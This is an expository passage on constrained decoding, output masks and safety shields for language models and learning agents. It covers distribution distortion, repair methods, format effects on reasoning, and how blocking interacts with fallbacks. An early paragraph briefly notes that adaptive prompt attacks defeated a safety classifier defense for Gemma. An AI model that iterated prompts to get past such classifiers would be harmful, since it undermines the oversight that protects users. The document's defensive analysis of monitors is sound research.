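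Masks meant to keep a model's output harmless also have the exact text in memory, but no grammar separates harmless text from harmful text. For example, "take two tablets every four hours" is good advice for one medicine and dangerous for another. Developers usually have to rely on a classifier instead. If they built a true output mask from one, they could prove that every finished text passes the classifier, but harmful texts that it wrongly accepts would still get through.

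People also search for such mistakes deliberately, which makes a learned boundary harder to rely on than its average error rate suggests. Nobody was trying to produce two spikes 1.2 seconds apart, and they are known to have caused only one accident in 28 million flight hours. But someone attacking a language model can keep changing the prompt until it works. For Gemma, the defense that stopped every known attack failed against more than half of the adaptive ones.

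## How masking changes which permitted output is chosen

The errors described so far came from a wrong rule, a wrong model of the world, a faulty measurement or a badly learned boundary. Even without any of these, a mask that permits every good output and blocks every output that breaks the rule can make a poor output far more likely than a good one.

Suppose a retailer has stores in New Orleans and Boston. A customer in New York asks a language model for the nearest store, and a mask allows only the names of those two cities. The model's first token is "New" 90% of the time and "Boston" 10% of the time. After "New", it writes "York" 99% of the time and "Orleans" 1% of the time. After "Boston", it stops 90% of the time and otherwise adds "Massachusetts", which the mask doesn't allow.

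The mask has to allow "New" because "New Orleans" is a valid answer, so the model still writes "New" 90% of the time. The mask then blocks "York", which leaves only "Orleans". In those cases, the model sends the customer to a store more than a thousand miles away, although the Boston store is only about 200 miles away.

Without a mask, the model writes "Boston" with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and "New Orleans" with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, so "Boston" is ten times as likely. To keep this ratio, the retailer could let the model write complete answers without a mask and discard the invalid ones. In 1,000 attempts, about 90 answers would be "Boston" and 9 would be "New Orleans", so about 91% of the valid answers would be "Boston". Statisticians call this *conditioning* on the whole output being valid.

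| Answer | No mask | Masking at each step | Conditioning on a valid answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 89.1% | 0% | 0% |
| New Orleans | 0.9% | 90% | 9% |
| Boston | 9% | 10% | 91% |
| Boston Massachusetts | 1% | 0% | 0% |

The difference comes from the rescaling after each masking step, which divides the surviving probabilities by their total, Z. Over a whole output y of T tokens, these divisions multiply:

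probability of y with a mask = p(y) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T),

where p(y) is its probability without one. For "New Orleans" this is 0.009 / (1 × 0.01) = 0.9, and for "Boston" it is 0.09 / (1 × 0.9) = 0.1. Conditioning divides both by the same number, the total probability of a valid answer, which is 0.099. Masking divides each output by a different number, and it gives the largest boost to outputs that the model was least inclined to finish.

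Lookahead doesn't prevent this, because it ignores how likely the valid endings are. Greedy decoding doesn't help either, since it also starts with "New".

*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and Li, 2025) gives a real example from programming. A user wants to compute the rank of a matrix in version 2.0 of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. This version no longer has the old function, matrix_rank, and uses linalg.matrix_rank instead. Without a mask, the model chooses the old name 57% of the time, the new name 19% of the time and matrix_power, which does something else, 0.2% of the time. With a mask that allows only existing functions, it chooses matrix_power 58% of the time and the correct function 20% of the time. The model often begins with "matrix_", the start of the old name, and the mask then blocks "rank" but still allows "power".

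Conditioning is only as good as the model's preferences. If the model wrongly preferred New Orleans to Boston, conditioning would preserve that mistake too.

### Getting closer to the conditioned distribution

Discarding invalid answers works for the retailer, who would need about ten attempts per valid answer, but almost every attempt at a long program in a strict format might fail. Computing the conditioned probabilities directly is also impractical, because the decoder would have to add up the probabilities of every valid ending after every possible token. Researchers have therefore looked for approximations.

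An early one was grammar-aligned decoding, which Park, Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024. Their algorithm, ASAp, generates a complete output with a mask, records how much probability the mask removed, and uses this record to adjust the probabilities for the next output. In the retailer's case, it would lower the probability of "New" after the first "New Orleans", because "New" rarely leads to a valid output. But the first customer would still get the bad answer, and a rule with many possible paths may require very many samples. In tests on four sets of formal-language problems, Li, Li and Li found that ASAp's outputs were on average slightly farther from the conditioned distribution than those of ordinary masking, even with up to 2,000 samples per problem.

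AdapTrack, their own method, uses the same information while it is still writing the first output. When the mask removes a lot of probability, AdapTrack recalculates how likely the earlier tokens should have been, and it may go back and change them. After "New", it finds that only 1% of the probability leads to a valid answer. It hasn't yet explored "Boston", so it assumes for now that everything after it is valid. The revised probability of "New" is

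(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1) ≈ 0.08.

Since the model chose "New" with probability 0.9, AdapTrack keeps it with probability 0.08 / 0.9, or about 9% of the time. Otherwise it goes back and writes "Boston".

Li, Li and Li tested this on 419 functions from an old version of TensorFlow, another machine-learning library, which have longer names in the new version. With the new names enforced, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B found the right function on its first attempt 6% of the time without a mask, 11% with a mask and 51% with AdapTrack. They chose this task to bring out the problem. On 1,000 files of real code that used the same functions, the model scored 31% with a mask and 42% with AdapTrack. On general programming tests, the gains over masking were mostly a few percentage points.

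AdapTrack called the language model about 20% more often than ordinary masking in one version of the TensorFlow test and 60% more often in the other. It also must be able to delete text, so it doesn't suit a program that shows or acts on each token immediately. Its proof covers the relative probabilities of only the outputs that AdapTrack explored.

*The Parser Already Knows* describes SHIM, a method that takes less computation because it learns a correction in advance. The ideal correction multiplies each allowed token's probability by the chance that the model would go on to write something valid without masking. One of the paper's examples allows 00000 and every five-digit string of zeros and ones that starts with 1, which makes 17 valid strings. If the model picks each digit at random, masking produces 00000 half the time, because both first digits are allowed and only one valid string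 starts with 0. Conditioning would produce it once in 17 times. The chance of finishing validly is 1/16 after a 0 and 1 after a 1, so multiplying by these chances makes a first digit of 1 sixteen times as likely as a 0, which matches conditioning.

SHIM estimates this chance from the candidate token and the parser's current position in the grammar, using 1,000 sample outputs for each grammar. A simple version came closer to the conditioned distribution than ordinary masking on 12 of 14 grammars. It took 2.5 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for the masking tool and 16.6 for ASAp. But SHIM needs training for each new grammar, and its estimates can be wrong. Ordinary masking did better on one of four database queries. SHIM's correction also doesn't directly use the user's question, so it could learn that "New" usually leads to an invalid answer but not that this depends on where the customer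 lives.

Other recent methods repeatedly revise a finished output, or develop several partial outputs at once and favor the more promising ones. Both use extra computation every time the model runs. Others train a second model, simple enough that a program can calculate the exact chance of a valid ending. This avoids repeated sampling, but the simpler model may imitate the language model poorly.

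### The projection tax

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, measure how far a mask moves a model from its usual behavior. At each step, they charge

log(1/Z),

where Z is again the total probability of the allowed tokens. If the model would have chosen an allowed token anyway, Z is 1 and the charge is zero. If the allowed tokens have only a 1% chance, the charge is about 4.6. Reddy and colleagues call the sum of these charges the *projection tax*. Averaged over the masked outputs, it equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the masked and unmasked models, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

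At each step, masking makes the smallest change, by this measure, that removes the forbidden tokens, much like the runtime monitor that makes the smallest safe correction. But these changes needn't add up to the smallest overall change. In the retailer's case, the average tax is 4.2 with masking and 2.3 with conditioning.

The tax also counts masking that leaves the relative probabilities of the valid outputs unchanged. For example, if every valid output starts with a curly brace, forcing the brace divides all their probabilities by the same number. Reddy and colleagues argue that forcing the brace can still do damage, because the model has to continue from a beginning it would rarely have written.

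In one example, a model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 in a format with a single field for the final answer. With a mask, it answered 27, which is the value of the intermediate step 2x − 1, instead of the correct answer, 14. Conditioning on the format probably wouldn't have helped, because every valid output gives the answer without any working.

The remedy, draft-conditioned constrained decoding, has two steps. The model first answers in ordinary text without a mask. Then, with that draft in its context, it writes the formatted version under a mask. The draft contains the reasoning and usually the answer, and it makes the required format more likely, so the mask changes less.

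Reddy and colleagues tested six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of mathematics problems and one set of logic problems. They counted an answer only if it was correct and in the right format. The average score rose from 32.9% with ordinary masking to 43.5% with drafts. On grade-school mathematics, the smallest model improved from 15% to 39% and the largest from 86% to 95%.

Because it writes a draft, the method took longer than ordinary masking on a set of 500 harder mathematics problems: 13% longer for a model with 7 billion parameters and 36% longer for one with 1 billion. It still did better when both methods had the same total number of tokens, so the extra text doesn't fully explain the gain.

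The second step also introduces errors. For the four models Reddy and colleagues examined, it turned a correct draft into a correct final answer only 73% to 84% of the time, and it almost never corrected a wrong one. The largest model's drafts were right on 76% of the harder problems, but its final answers were right on only 59%.

### Does masking harm reasoning?

The dispute over reasoning began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which reported that language models reasoned worse when they had to answer in formats such as JSON, and that stricter formats generally did more harm. The study used another language model to extract each final answer, to avoid penalizing models for formatting mistakes.

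Tam and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo did much worse at joining the last letters of several words in OpenAI's JSON mode than when the prompt merely asked for JSON. This was because every response in JSON mode put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the model answered before it had done any reasoning. A newer model, GPT-4o mini, did slightly better on this task with an enforced schema (86%) than in free text (83%), but slightly worse on arithmetic (92% against 95%). Tam and colleagues also found that JSON mode often helped with classification, such as choosing among 49 possible diagnoses, perhaps because it narrowed the range of answers.

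Requesting a format in the prompt can affect a model's reasoning, and so can enforcing that format with a mask. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the two effects separately by giving models the same prompt with and without a mask. Across six open models, three reasoning tests and four formats, requesting a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6 points.

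The formatting request seems to lower accuracy partly by changing how much the models write. Formatted answers were usually shorter than free-text ones, by a median of 162 tokens. Correct free-text answers were most likely to become wrong where the length changed most, with or without a mask. The models recovered most of the lost accuracy when they answered in free text first and then reformatted the answer.

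Three of the four commercial models in the study lost little or no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format, but a mask can still do serious damage by itself. One of the three, GPT-5.4 nano, lost 59 points of accuracy on mathematics problems when a mask enforced XML, a format that marks each part of a text with tags. It often filled the answer field with a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of doing the calculation. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained the model on masked JSON and that the training didn't carry over to other formats.

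Reddy and colleagues blame the mask much more. On the harder mathematics problems, their largest model scored 76% with a plain prompt, 71% when the prompt described the format and 48% when a mask enforced it. But the first two figures count correct answers in any format. In their main results, which also require the right format, the same model scored 47% with a prompt alone and 48% with a mask. The unmasked model apparently gave many of its correct answers outside the required format. This would explain both results, because a mask prevents the model from reasoning outside the format, but a program that can read only that format couldn't have used those answers.

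*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, October 2026) defends masking. Ten of the study's eleven open models solved the tasks, and the other reformatted answers. The researchers changed only the mask, keeping the prompt and the expected format the same. They distinguished masks that only enforce a format from masks that also use what the task reveals about the answer.

The largest gain from the second kind was 17.4 percentage points, on a task where Llama 3 8B had to join the last letters of four names, reasoning freely before it gave its answer in JSON. It scored 53.6% both without a mask and with a mask for the JSON format, and 71.0% when the mask also required an answer of exactly four letters. In one such correction, a model correctly listed the last letters of Camilo, Becky, Eliza and Rebecca as o, y, a and a, but then answered "oya". With the four-letter rule it answered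 "oyaa".

So the mask mostly corrected mistakes the model made when copying out an answer it had already worked out. The gains tended to be smaller for stronger models. Qwen3.5-27B, the largest model that solved this task, improved from 93.9% to 95.7%.

The study also proves a theorem, which follows from the formula for masked outputs. If the mask permits the right answer y*, then

probability of y* with a mask = p(y*) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T) ≥ p(y*),

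because no Z is greater than 1. Masking can therefore never make the right answer less likely. The paper calls its assumption "soundness", but in the terms used here it is completeness, since it requires that the mask doesn't block a good output.

The theorem has two other conditions. First, the model's reasoning has to be the same with and without the mask. If the mask also covers the reasoning, as it does when the model reasons inside a JSON field, the theorem doesn't apply, and the researchers acknowledge that masking could then help or hurt. For example, forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" usually helped, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score on a set of competition problems by 6.6%.

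Second, a correct answer in the wrong format counts as wrong. Gemma 2 9B often solved grade-school problems but didn't return the plain JSON that the prompt required, so it scored 0% without a mask and 86.7% with one. When it could reason freely and put only the final answer in JSON, it scored 82.9% without a mask and 86.7% with one. The researchers also count JSON inside a code block as a failure, although many programs can read it. They point out that anyone who would accept such an answer has to write a mask that permits it, or the theorem's main assumption fails.

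The evidence mostly favors letting a model reason before a mask applies, but it doesn't settle how much harm a mask on the final answer can still do. Reddy and colleagues tested a small reasoning model with the mask applied only to its final answer. Its score on the harder mathematics problems fell from 63% to 51%, while their two-step method kept it at 63%. Most of the disputed experiments also used small open models. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a causal analysis that found no effect of output format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

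The theorem is also consistent with the retailer's customers getting bad directions. Masking raises the probability of the right answer, "Boston", from 9% to 10%, while conditioning would raise it to 91%. Masking also changes the model's usual answer from New York, an error that a simple check against the list of stores would catch, to New Orleans, which is also wrong but passes the check.

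## What is lost when the permitted set leaves out good outputs

In the retailer's example, the mask permitted the right answer but made it rare. Many masks and shields block some right answers. Their designers usually know this and accept it, because checking a complicated rule exactly is often infeasible.

A compiler, which translates code into a form that a computer can run, checks only finished programs, so the designers of a mask have to rebuild the language's rules to work on fragments. The TypeScript compiler has more than 427,000 lines of code, according to Mündler and colleagues, whose own mask for TypeScript has about 11,000. *Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 600,000 lines for the compiler of the programming language Rust. For some rules, more effort wouldn't help, because no algorithm can always tell whether a fragment has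 a valid ending, as Nagy and colleagues noted.

When a mask can't determine whether a token is valid, it has to either allow the token or block it. The mask alone can provide the guarantee only if it blocks every such token, which makes it incomplete.

### A TypeScript mask that helped

Mündler and colleagues chose blocking. Their mask keeps a list of the variables and functions the program has defined so far, and their types, and allows the model to use a name only if it is on that list or built into TypeScript. It also requires type annotations in some places where TypeScript doesn't, because generated code often failed to compile without them.

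Six open models were tested on HumanEval and MBPP, two standard sets of short programming problems with automatic tests. When the models wrote functions from a description, the mask reduced compilation errors by an average of 75% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP. In one case, DeepSeek Coder 33B wrote a function to find a number's largest divisor, but it returned nothing when the input was negative. The mask prevented the function from ending there, and the model added a line that returns 1.

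The gain in correct programs was smaller. The share that passed the tests rose by an average of 3.5% of its original value. For Qwen-2.5-32B on HumanEval, it rose from 79.6% to 81.8%. The average gain from the mask was larger, at 37%, when the models had to repair programs that didn't compile.

These figures depend on how the researchers used the mask. It didn't cover all of TypeScript, and they wanted to estimate what a mask that did would achieve. So they first had the model write each program without the mask, and generated a new one with it only if the first failed to compile. The gaps in the mask therefore couldn't spoil a program that compiled without it.

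### The same mask on every program

Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, used the same mask, models and problem sets, but applied the mask to every program. They generated about 104,000 programs, half of them without a mask, and gave the model 300 seconds or 1,000 tokens for each. They also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. At 0.1, the lowest they used, a model nearly always picks its most probable token. The table shows the share of HumanEval programs that passed the tests at that setting:

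| Model | No mask | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 35.7% | 32.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.4% | 50.5% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 70.4% | 67.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 82.3% | 72.3% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 74.8% | 68.0% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 50.3% | 46.5% |

The unmasked model scored higher in each of the 24 such comparisons across all models, problem sets and temperatures, and the difference was statistically significant in 22.

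Without the mask, 98.1% of Qwen-2.5-32B's programs already compiled, so there was little room for improvement, and with the mask the share fell to 90.9%. The mask enforces the compiler's rules, but its guarantee covers only finished programs. Some masked programs ran out of time or tokens, and the checking software sometimes crashed.

To explain the losses, Biagiola and colleagues compare three sets of programs, which they call languages:

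- The *target language* contains the programs that people want, here all valid TypeScript.
- The *model language* contains the programs that the model is reasonably likely to write.
- The *constrained language* contains the programs that the mask permits.

The loss comes from programs that are in the target language and that the model would write, but that the mask forbids. A mask can leave out much of the language without loss if the model would never have written those programs. For example, a mask that permits only the features of Java 8, an old version of the language, does no harm to a model trained only on Java 8.

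The TypeScript mask excluded many programs that the models wrote and that compiled. Biagiola and colleagues ran the mask's checker on the 4,231 compiling programs that Gemma-2-2B wrote for HumanEval without the mask. The checker rejected 982 of them, or 23%.

One of the refused programs takes a number n and returns how many even and how many odd palindromes there are from 1 to n. Palindromes are numbers such as 121 that read the same in both directions. The model wrote a loop that calls a function named isPalindrome for each number, and defined isPalindrome further down. TypeScript allows this order, but the mask blocks the call because isPalindrome is not yet on the mask's list of defined names when the model writes it.

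With the mask on, the model wrote "is" but couldn't continue with "Palindrome". It continued with "NaN" instead, which the mask allowed because isNaN is a built-in function. isNaN tests whether a value is *not* a number. Every value in the loop is a number, so the test always fails and neither count increases. For n = 3, the right answer is one even palindrome (2) and two odd ones (1 and 3), but a program with isNaN in both tests returns zero for both. The model then tried to put the missing logic in a helper function called isN, but nothing in the program calls it, so the code compiles without errors and still gives the wrong answer.

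In other runs, after being forced to write isNaN, the model repeated the same text until it reached the limit. The model also assigned the lowest probabilities to the unfinished programs. On problems that a model solved both with and without the mask, the two sets of programs were about equally probable. These results support the view that the mask did damage by pushing the model away from what it would normally write. The theorem that masking can't make the right answer less likely doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the mask permits the right answer.

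The two studies are compatible because they measured the mask's effect on different sets of programs. Mündler and colleagues looked only at programs that had already failed, while Biagiola and colleagues looked at all programs, most of which were correct without the mask. Together they suggest that a programmer with an incomplete mask should let the model write without it, run the compiler, and use the mask only if the program fails. This requires a second attempt after each failure and an exact check of finished outputs, which is available for programming languages but not for many other kinds of rules.

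### One forbidden space

TypeScript is so complicated that it is hard to isolate the effect of incompleteness. Biagiola and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with TOML, a configuration file format whose grammar is simple enough to enforce in full. They had three models write TOML documents from descriptions, running each of the 100 tasks ten times per model. They compared no mask, a mask with the complete grammar, and four masks that each removed one optional feature.

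None of the four removals limits what data a document can hold. For example, the usual way to write a setting is "port = 8080". One of the masks forbids only the space before the equals sign, so the model has to write "port= 8080", which means the same thing. The table shows how often the document matched the reference solution exactly. (The comparison presumably ignored spacing, since documents written without spaces could match.)

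| Mask | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-32B | Qwen3-Coder-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 40.3% | 62.5% |
| Complete grammar | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| No comments | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| No dotted keys (a shorthand for nested data) | 48.8% | 41.3% | 63.0% |
| No optional spaces | 33.9% | 29.2% | 15.7% |
| No space before the equals sign | 28.6% | 39.7% | 1.9% |

The complete grammar greatly helped the smallest model, because about 40% of its unmasked documents contained errors. It made no difference to the largest model, which almost never broke the syntax. Forbidding comments or dotted keys did not lower scores, but forbidding one space reduced the largest model's score to almost zero.

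Most of that collapse came from documents that the model never finished. With the space forbidden, 97% of its attempts ran out of time or tokens, compared with 8% under the complete grammar. The limits were 60 seconds and 512 tokens, so the model might have finished some of these documents under more generous ones. Oddly, forbidding every optional space harmed the largest model less than forbidding just one, possibly because people often write "port=8080" but hardly ever "port= 8080", so the stricter rule produces a more familiar format. Qwen-2.5-32B shows the opposite pattern, though, and forbidding the single space barely affected it.

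Even the complete grammar can't rule out duplicate keys, and the experiment also shows how often they occur. Without a mask, Qwen-2.5-32B produced 102 invalid documents out of 1,000, and 66 of them had duplicate keys. With the complete grammar, it produced 66 invalid documents, which suggests that the mask removed all the syntax errors and none of the duplicate keys. Only 19 of Gemma-2-2B's 411 invalid documents had duplicate keys, so the grammar could prevent a much larger share of its errors.

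The study covers only open models with 2 to 80 billion parameters, not the leading commercial models. Within this range, more capable models gained less from a complete mask, but greater capability didn't reliably protect against an incomplete one. The strongest TypeScript model and the strongest TOML model had the largest drops in the two experiments.

### Fitting the model to the mask

If the harm comes from a mismatch between the model and the mask, engineers can change either one. Biagiola and colleagues changed the model by training it on the problems for which the TypeScript checker had accepted fewer than one in ten of the model's programs. The reward was 1 for each program the checker accepted and 0 for any other.

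The models learned to stay within the mask. On HumanEval, the checker accepted 92% of programs generated without the mask, up from 72%, and unfinished programs became much rarer. With the mask on, Qwen-2.5-32B's score rose from 72.3% to 77.6%, about halfway to its unmasked score of 82%. On MBPP, its masked score rose from 70.1% to 76.3%, still below its unmasked score of 80.1%.

For Gemma-2-2B on HumanEval, the gap between masked and unmasked programs nearly closed because the unmasked score fell from 35.7% to 32.8%, while the masked score stayed at 32%. Biagiola and colleagues attribute the fall to the reward, which depends on whether a program's types are correct and not on whether it solves the problem. A program that calls isNaN instead of isPalindrome would get the full reward. The training problems also came from the same sets as the test problems, so the gains on problems from other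 sets may be smaller.

*Learning to Guarantee Type Correctness in Code Generation through Type-Guided Program Synthesis* (2025) points out that outside enforcement doesn't change the model's own reasoning. A model that misjudges which code has correct types may give the right program a low probability, and training can address that misjudgment in a way that a mask can't.

*Language Models Need Some Space* (Cesario 2026), a student poster at the programming-languages conference PLDI, proposes intervening earlier, by changing the training data, the programming language or the design of the neural network. For example, if every TOML file in the training data used the same spacing, a mask that required this spacing would probably do no harm. Cesario also co-wrote the TypeScript and TOML study, so the poster isn't independent support for its findings. Both works argue that a mask should exclude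 every invalid program, even if it also excludes some valid ones, and that engineers should then reduce the resulting loss.

The lead author of the TypeScript mask has since moved the other way. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues built a checker for Rust that aims never to reject a fragment that the model could still complete. One of their examples shows why even an exact mask can be a poor tool. A model is writing a function that does three things in order:

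1. It makes "tag" a view of the first few characters of a message.
2. It deletes those characters from the message.
3. It reads "tag".

Rust forbids changing the message while a view of it is still in use. The fix is to make "tag" a copy in the first step. But the error becomes unavoidable only in the third step, when the model types a period after "tag", and an exact mask would block that period. The model can't go back to fix the first step, and it isn't told why the period was blocked. It can only continue validly by extending "tag" into a longer name and defining that name later.

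The new tool fills the gaps in the fragment with placeholders and runs the ordinary Rust compiler on the result. If the compiler rejects it, the model receives the error message and can revise what it has already written. For a small language modeled on Rust, the researchers proved that this procedure never rejects a fragment that has a valid ending. The tradeoff is that it accepts some fragments with no valid ending, which the compiler catches when the file is finished. In tests with seven models, including commercial ones, the tool led to fewer compilation errors and more correct programs than checking only the finished file in most combinations of model and task.

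### What a cautious shield costs

An agent that acts in the world can't try first without a mask and then check the result, because its actions take effect immediately. Its shield has to screen actions beforehand, and if it blocks too much, the agent may do its task less well, or harm may become more likely than it would have been without the block.

Usefulness is easier to lose than safety. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) observes that a shield that permits only halting always meets the safety requirement, and calls it "safe and useless". A shield should therefore forbid as little as possible, but counting the forbidden actions is a bad way to measure this. Suppose a robot starts in a corner of a room with a pit in the middle. Blocking the two moves out of the corner keeps the robot safe and takes fewer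 blocks than fencing off the pit. The paper instead weights each action by how often an agent pursuing the task would use it. By that measure, fencing off the pit is better, because the agent has to leave the corner to do its task but would never step into the pit.

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured the trade-off in five simulated environments. Their shield is given the possible outcomes of each action but not their probabilities, which it estimates while the agent learns. The estimates start as wide ranges, and the cautious form of the shield assumes the worst value in each. For example, if an action's risk lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, the cautious shield blocks it.

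In one environment, the agent earns rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well that may drag it in, and the later checkpoints are more dangerous. In another, it chooses at a crossroads between a safe road and one that pays more but carries a risk at every step. The researchers varied how many steps ahead the shield calculates risk, with a limit of 5%:

| Steps ahead | Gravity well: reward | Gravity well: unsafe runs | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe runs |
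|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.61 | 47.1% | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| 50 | 19.36 | 13.2% | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| 100 | 8.27 | 4.0% | 5.12 | 0.0% |
| 200 | 1.24 | 1.5% | 5.12 | 0.0% |

At the crossroads, looking 100 steps ahead removes all the danger and a little under half the reward, which many people would accept. Near the gravity well, looking 200 steps ahead instead of 100 cuts the remaining reward by 85% and makes 2.5% of runs safer. Whether that is worth it depends on how bad a crash is. In the other three environments, the lookahead made little difference to safety.

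A cautious shield also keeps an agent from learning. Brorholt and colleagues point out that their shield can't distinguish actions known to be risky from actions tried too little. It blocks both, so the agent never collects the data that would show which of the little-tried actions are safe. When they allowed the agent to explore only within the shield, it stopped trying new actions once the shield had found one acceptable route. In two environments, this kept the agent from finding better routes. Their solution is to let the agent choose a random action 5% of the time, including actions that the shield forbids. This works, but it switches the shield off at random moments, which wouldn't be acceptable for a real aircraft.

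Part of the loss comes from allowing no risk, as the water-tank shield of Alshiekh and colleagues does. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a shield for the video game Snake stopped the snake from eating apples, its main source of reward, whenever there was a slight risk of a collision.

A limit above zero relaxes this but creates another problem. With a limit of zero, a shield can guarantee safety without interfering with any safe policy. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any limit between zero and one, there are environments where no shield can do both. A simple example based on the proof is a delivery robot that may lose its parcel with a probability of at most 50%. A coin toss sends the robot along a northern or a southern route, and each route has a shortcut on which it is certain to lose the parcel.

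| Where the robot takes the shortcut | Chance of losing the parcel | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the north | 50% | yes |
| Only in the south | 50% | yes |
| On both routes | 100% | no |

A shield that leaves the first two policies alone has to permit both the northern and the southern shortcut, so it also permits the third policy, which is unsafe. The shield observes only the route that the robot is on, but whether the shortcut is acceptable there depends on what the robot would have done on the other route. To block the third policy, it therefore has to reject at least one safe policy. Designers of type systems accept incompleteness because an exact check is too hard to build or compute, but here no amount of computation would remove it.

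Shields vary widely in how many safe actions they block. In one test by Heck and colleagues, an agent had to cross a slippery corridor with a pit. Its own risk of falling in was 12.5%, and the limit was 20%, so it needed no shield. A classical zero-risk shield still let through only 2% of its actions. The researchers' new shields, which require records of the agent's behavior, start from the classical one and add choices from those records, keeping each only if the riskiest policy the shield would then permit stays within the limit. These shields let through 94% to 97% of the agent's actions while still guaranteeing the limit. The result depends on the order in which the choices are tested, since permitting a northern shortcut first rules out a southern one.

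Shields don't always reduce performance. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), a shield had little effect in one pursuit game because the collisions it prevented were very unlikely and the agent usually had an equally good alternative. In a test by Pranger and Könighofer, an agent had to reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling opponent. A zero-risk shield handled avoiding the opponent, which was the harder part of the task, and the agent quickly learned to reach the goal. Without the shield, the agent never learned to avoid the opponent, so its reward stayed low throughout training.

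A shielded agent's performance also depends on whether it trained with the shield or received it only afterward. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) compared the two approaches. Agents trained with the shield learned a nearly optimal strategy within its limits. Agents that received it after training could have learned an unsafe strategy that conflicted with it, so each intervention could do more damage. This resembles the result of training Qwen-2.5-32B on its mask, except that the shielded agents' reward came from the task and not just from obeying the rule.

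### When blocking an action makes harm more likely

There is less evidence that leaving out good outputs reduces safety, but Brorholt and colleagues found a case. In their aircraft environment, the agent has to keep its distance from another plane that changes altitude at random. The cautious shields didn't reliably produce safer policies there than the optimistic ones, which assume the best value in each range. Their explanation is that the agent finds an imperfect route early and follows it often, so the shield's estimates for that route become precise. The estimates for other routes still have wide ranges, so a cautious shield rates those routes as worse and keeps the agent on the first one, even if a safer one exists.

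Suppose the robot near the stairwell has a risk limit of 5%. It has turned left many times, and the shield estimates the risk of a left turn at 10% to 14%. It has turned right only twice, so the estimate for a right turn is 1% to 40%, although the true risk is 3%.

| Action | Estimated risk | What a cautious shield assumes | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 10–14% | 14% | 12% |
| Turn right | 1–40% | 40% | 3% |

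Neither action meets the limit under the cautious assumption, so the shield falls back on the one that looks less risky and permits only the left turn. This rules out the right turn, which was the only safe action. Because the robot now never turns right, the estimate never improves.

In the aircraft environment, the shield was in this fallback mode most of the time. When the researchers recalculated the shield every 250 training runs, the final policy was unsafe in 12.9% of runs, compared with 7.0% when they recalculated it every 2,000. This fits their explanation, since a shield's early commitments are based on less data.

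If the model is accurate, the fallback can't remove the safest action. Pranger and Könighofer define theirs the same way. If every action exceeds the limit, their shield permits only those with the lowest risk. Such a shield reduces safety only if something else is wrong, such as the model's probabilities or a sensor reading that makes the right command look dangerous, as on Qantas Flight 72.

The written rule can also fail to account for the harm that a blocked output would have prevented. Suppose a clinic uses a language model to sort patients' messages, and a mask allows only the labels "routine" and "this week". A patient writes about sudden chest pain. Without the mask, the model might have answered "emergency". The clinic's software would have rejected that label as invalid, and a member of staff might have looked into the error. With the mask, the model answers "this week", and the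 patient gets an appointment later in the week.

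## When the mask blocks an output: stopping, refusing and handing over

The clinic's patient got a late appointment because of what the software did after it blocked "emergency". A filter is only as safe as this next step. The clinic had four ways to respond:

| Response | Result for the patient |
|---|---|
| Choose another permitted option | The model writes "this week", and the software books an appointment |
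| Stop | The message stays unsorted until someone notices it |
| Refuse with a message | The software tells the patient that it couldn't sort the message and gives a number to call |
| Hand over to a backup | A nurse reads the message |

With an output mask alone, the decoder always picks another permitted option. To avoid this, the clinic could add a label such as "needs a nurse" to the permitted list. It could also use Z, the total probability of the permitted tokens, which the decoder calculates anyway. If the model gave the blocked label "emergency" a probability of 0.95, Z would be at most 0.05, and the program could send the message to a nurse instead of forcing a label.

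A refusal message helps only if someone can act on it in time. The monitors for tool calls described earlier can return the reason they blocked a call, so the agent can, for example, confirm the customer's identity and try again. Handing over also depends on someone being available, and if the nurse has gone home for the night, it has the same effect as stopping.

### When stopping is safe

If a monitor blocks an email before an assistant sends it, nothing outside the computer has changed and nothing is left half done. The draft's owner can correct it and send it later, though the delay might matter if the email was urgent.

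An aircraft can't stop in the air. If a monitor blocks a pilot's command without replacing it, the aircraft keeps moving at hundreds of miles an hour, and the result may be worse than if the command had gone through.

Software tasks can have the same problem. Suppose an agent is moving $200 between two bank accounts in separate databases. It has to subtract the money from one account and then add it to the other. A monitor allows the agent ten changes an hour, and the subtraction is the tenth. The monitor blocks the addition, and if the agent stops there, $200 is missing. The agent can't undo the subtraction either, because that would also be an eleventh change.

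A single database usually prevents this by applying a group of changes either all together or not at all, but two separate databases need extra software to coordinate them. Without that software, the monitor must allow the subtraction only if at least two changes remain, so that one is left to finish the transfer or, as a fallback, undo it. With fewer, the subtraction leads to a state that isn't viable.

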